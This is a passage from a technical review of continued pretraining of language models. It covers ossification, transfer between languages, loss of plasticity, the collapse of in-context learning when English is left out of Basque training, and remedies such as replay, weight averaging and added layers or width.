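Pretraining on English harmed very small models that were then trained on a lot of Python. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. The pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a new model needed to get close to its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare pretraining to a bad set of starting weights from which the model has trouble recovering. Mechanisms learned from English may have persisted and taken up capacity needed for Python. However, the team used training settings tuned for English text, and better settings might have removed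 the problem.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found a similar reversal for natural languages in much larger models. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a model already trained on a broad mixture of languages. The pretrained models did better at first, but those started from random weights overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Most CPT projects stop before that point or use larger models, for which the crossover comes later.

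Pretraining on more of the same data may not fully prepare a model for a new kind of text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a "transfer gap" as the loss that would remain on the new text even with unlimited pretraining data. A model can only remove this loss by learning from the new text, though possibly by adjusting old circuits.

#### Which languages help each other

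Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much training on one language helps another, for 1,444 pairings of 38 languages. They compared a model trained on two languages in equal parts with a model trained only on the target language. A score of zero means the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so on average the languages interfered with each other, but less when they shared a script.

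Script had a larger effect than language family. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign that languages help each other mainly through shared word pieces. Their explanation fits the routing in OLMoE's last layers, which followed shared tokens more closely than family. It fits less well with the experiments of Artetxe and colleagues, whose models transferred well without any shared word pieces. But those experiments tested whether transfer is possible, while the *ATLAS* scores measure how efficient it is.

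### Models that have become harder to change

Long training can also reduce a model's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for it in eight models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

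The larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, as they would if they could reuse more and more from the other languages. Eventually, all eight models got worse at it. The turning point came later in larger models, roughly according to this formula:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These figures are far outside the range the team tested, but they agree with earlier fine-tuning results from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' summary of that paper, models with one billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining,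 while models with seven billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* argues that the damage is worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining data, as a little-known language would be.

The effects in the Vietnamese test were small. Even the largest model improved by little more than 1.5% before the decline. Three of the models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so changing languages wasn't the only cause of the decline.

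Loss of plasticity might make a model less able to build new mechanisms and so more dependent on old ones. The team counted dormant neurons, those with no more than 1% of the average activity in their layer. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the neurons in one layer became dormant. These neurons are useful as spare capacity only if training can bring them back into use. The count may also be misleading, because the team measured activity on Vietnamese text, which the models had never seen, so a neuron that responds only to Russian would look dormant. Dormancy also can't fully explain the loss of plasticity, because the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three sizes examined in detail, but its dormant neurons didn't increase after the fifth cycle.

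A model that has lost some plasticity can still be a better starting point than random weights. *FIRE* (2026) reports that longer pretraining raised the loss a language model reached in a second phase of training, but that resetting all its weights before this phase didn't improve the result. The models in *ATLAS* needed well over 100 billion tokens before training from scratch gave better results than starting from a pretrained model.

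### Leaving English out of the mixture

The mixture of the new data can matter even when the new data is tiny compared with the original corpus. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 10,000 steps, using a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens. One run used only Basque, and in another 20% of the tokens were English. They kept the original vocabulary.

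They tested the models on Basque exam, trivia and reading questions written by native speakers. They also designed a test of in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from it, such as the largest number. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new list. The test contains no Basque or English sentences, so a model that could already do it shouldn't need to learn anything new for it.

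| Training | Perplexity on Basque | Basque questions | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 7B) | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque, with English in the first 1,000 steps only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| Basque only, through LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |

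The first two runs learned to predict Basque about equally well. But in the run without English, in-context learning fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. The score on Basque questions rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the run with English, a rise the Basque-only run never showed. The damage to in-context learning therefore happened long before it showed in the scores on Basque questions.

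The collapse coincided with an unusually large change in the weights. In its first 10 steps, the Basque-only model moved further from the original weights than the model also trained on English did in its whole run. Training could have destroyed the circuits for in-context learning, or changed the vectors they receive so that they no longer worked. The size of the weight change doesn't show which happened, and Elhady and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals. A good first test would be to copy the original layers back into the damaged model, one group at a time.

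#### Why equal loss isn't enough

Two models can evidently reach nearly the same loss with different sets of working mechanisms. The loss is an average over all the tokens in ordinary Basque text, and very few of those tokens may depend on inferring a rule from a list of examples. A model can lose that ability with almost no increase in its loss.

This limits what we can learn about mechanisms from the studies of transfer and plasticity, because they rely on loss. Even a sudden rise in test scores doesn't necessarily mean that a new mechanism has formed. The Basque scores jumped only in the model that had kept its old ability to learn from examples, and that model may have learned enough Basque to use that ability.

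The harm from leaving English out of the mixture depends on how well the base model already knows the language. Llama 3.1 8B started with a perplexity of only 2.18 on Basque, and leaving English out lowered its score on Basque questions by just 0.9 points. Including English didn't always fully protect in-context learning. In Arabic, the score fell from 44.7% to 32.6% with English in the mixture and to 23.8% without it.

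#### The remedies

Including English only in the first 1,000 steps was just as useful. This suggests that English mainly protects existing mechanisms during the abrupt change of language, rather than teaching the model anything it needs later.

Weight averaging worked without any English in the training data. After every step, the team set each weight to 92% of its previous value plus 8% of its new one. By this formula, the weights move only 8% as far as usual, which is the same as cutting the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000008. But when the team lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 instead, perplexity fell only to 8.29 and the score on Basque questions didn't improve, so the formula alone can't explain why averaging worked so much better.

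LoRA preserved most of the model's in-context learning but hardly improved its Basque scores. To improve at Basque, the model evidently had to connect its old mechanisms to the language as well as keep them.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that replay can help with new languages even when there is as much new data as old. The team trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount each of French and German. More replay reduced forgetting and also lowered the loss on each new language right after training on it. This fits the idea that old mechanisms are useful for new languages, but the runs with replay also received more training. For 25% replay, for example, the team kept the amount of new text the same and made each batch a third larger.

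### How much room does a new language need?

Longpre and colleagues trained models from scratch on different numbers of languages. They estimated that serving four times as many languages, without a higher loss in any of them, takes only 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much total data, which is about a third less data per language. A model would need far more parameters if every language had its own complete system, so these figures suggest extensive sharing. However, the models learned the languages together, not one after another.

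Some developers add parameters for the new data and freeze the original ones. This reduces forgetting and confines whatever the model learns to the added parameters, which makes these models unusually good places to look for new mechanisms.

#### Adding layers

In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) enlarge a model by copying some of its layers. To choose which layers to copy, they remove each layer of the base model in turn and measure how much the loss on general text rises. In the models they tested, removing early layers raised the loss most. They copy the layers whose removal raises it least and set the copies' output weights to zero, so the enlarged model initially behaves exactly like the original. They then train only the copies, using smaller steps for the parts that are more important for general text.

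The table compares this method with others on a small Qwen3 model. LLaMA Pro, an earlier method, also trains only added layers but spaces them evenly through the model. The general knowledge scores are from the models trained on mathematics.

| Method | General knowledge | Mathematics word problems | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.6% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| CPT of all parameters | 60.1% | 51.9% | 48.5% |
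| The same with replay | 60.7% | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| LLaMA Pro | 61.5% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| ADEPT | 62.6% | 70.5% | 50.8% |

Ordinary CPT on mathematics made the model worse at mathematics, so it is a weak baseline. But ADEPT also improved on the base model by 13 points without any loss of general knowledge, so the added layers are clearly useful. They started as copies of old layers, though, so their heads and neurons may still perform the same functions with better-tuned weights.

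#### Adding width

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, instead make every layer wider. Each token's vector x gets an extra part, x_new, and each weight matrix W gets three extra blocks:

original part of the output = W x + A x_new

new part of the output = B x + C x_new

W stays frozen. In the version Lee and colleagues call SCALE-Preserve, A is also frozen, at zero, so the new part of the network can't send anything to the original part, which computes exactly what it did before. The new part can still read the old features through B, but it can affect the predictions only at the end, where the model adds the new part's scores to the original ones. In SCALE-Adapt, A starts at zero but training can change it, so the new part can also send information into the old circuits.

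They tested the idea by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.2 1B on Korean. SCALE-Preserve's original activations didn't change, while those of LLaMA Pro shifted abruptly after about 1,000 steps. But SCALE-Preserve was limited in what it could learn. When Lee and colleagues let training change A in more layers, the model learned Korean better and forgot more English.

This trade-off is indirect evidence for reuse. If the new part had formed a complete Korean system of its own, a connection back into the old layers should have made little difference. The model seems to learn better when new components can pass their results to old ones. But training A also adds trainable parameters, so a fair comparison would give SCALE-Preserve as many in its other blocks.

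Results from varying the starting values of the new blocks support the same conclusion. The model learned Korean better when B started as a compressed version of the original weights than when it started from random values. Starting from the compressed weights gives B access to combinations of features that the old layers already used.

#### Do the added parts contain anything new?

Neither study tested what the added parts compute. Removing them would be easy, since this restores the original model exactly, but it would only show that the new abilities depend on them. The abilities could depend on a new layer that only amplifies an old feature that was too weak to affect the output.

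SCALE-Preserve offers a better test because its original activations stay unchanged beside the new ones. Researchers could train a linear map on Korean and English text to predict the new part's activations from the original activations in all the layers up to that point. If they replaced the new part with these predictions and the model kept its Korean scores, the new part would only be recombining features the base model already had. If the scores fell, they could look for a new mechanism in whatever the map had failed to predict. They would also need to compare the model with a second one that had the same added width but further training on English, because any added network will learn something that a linear map can't reproduce.
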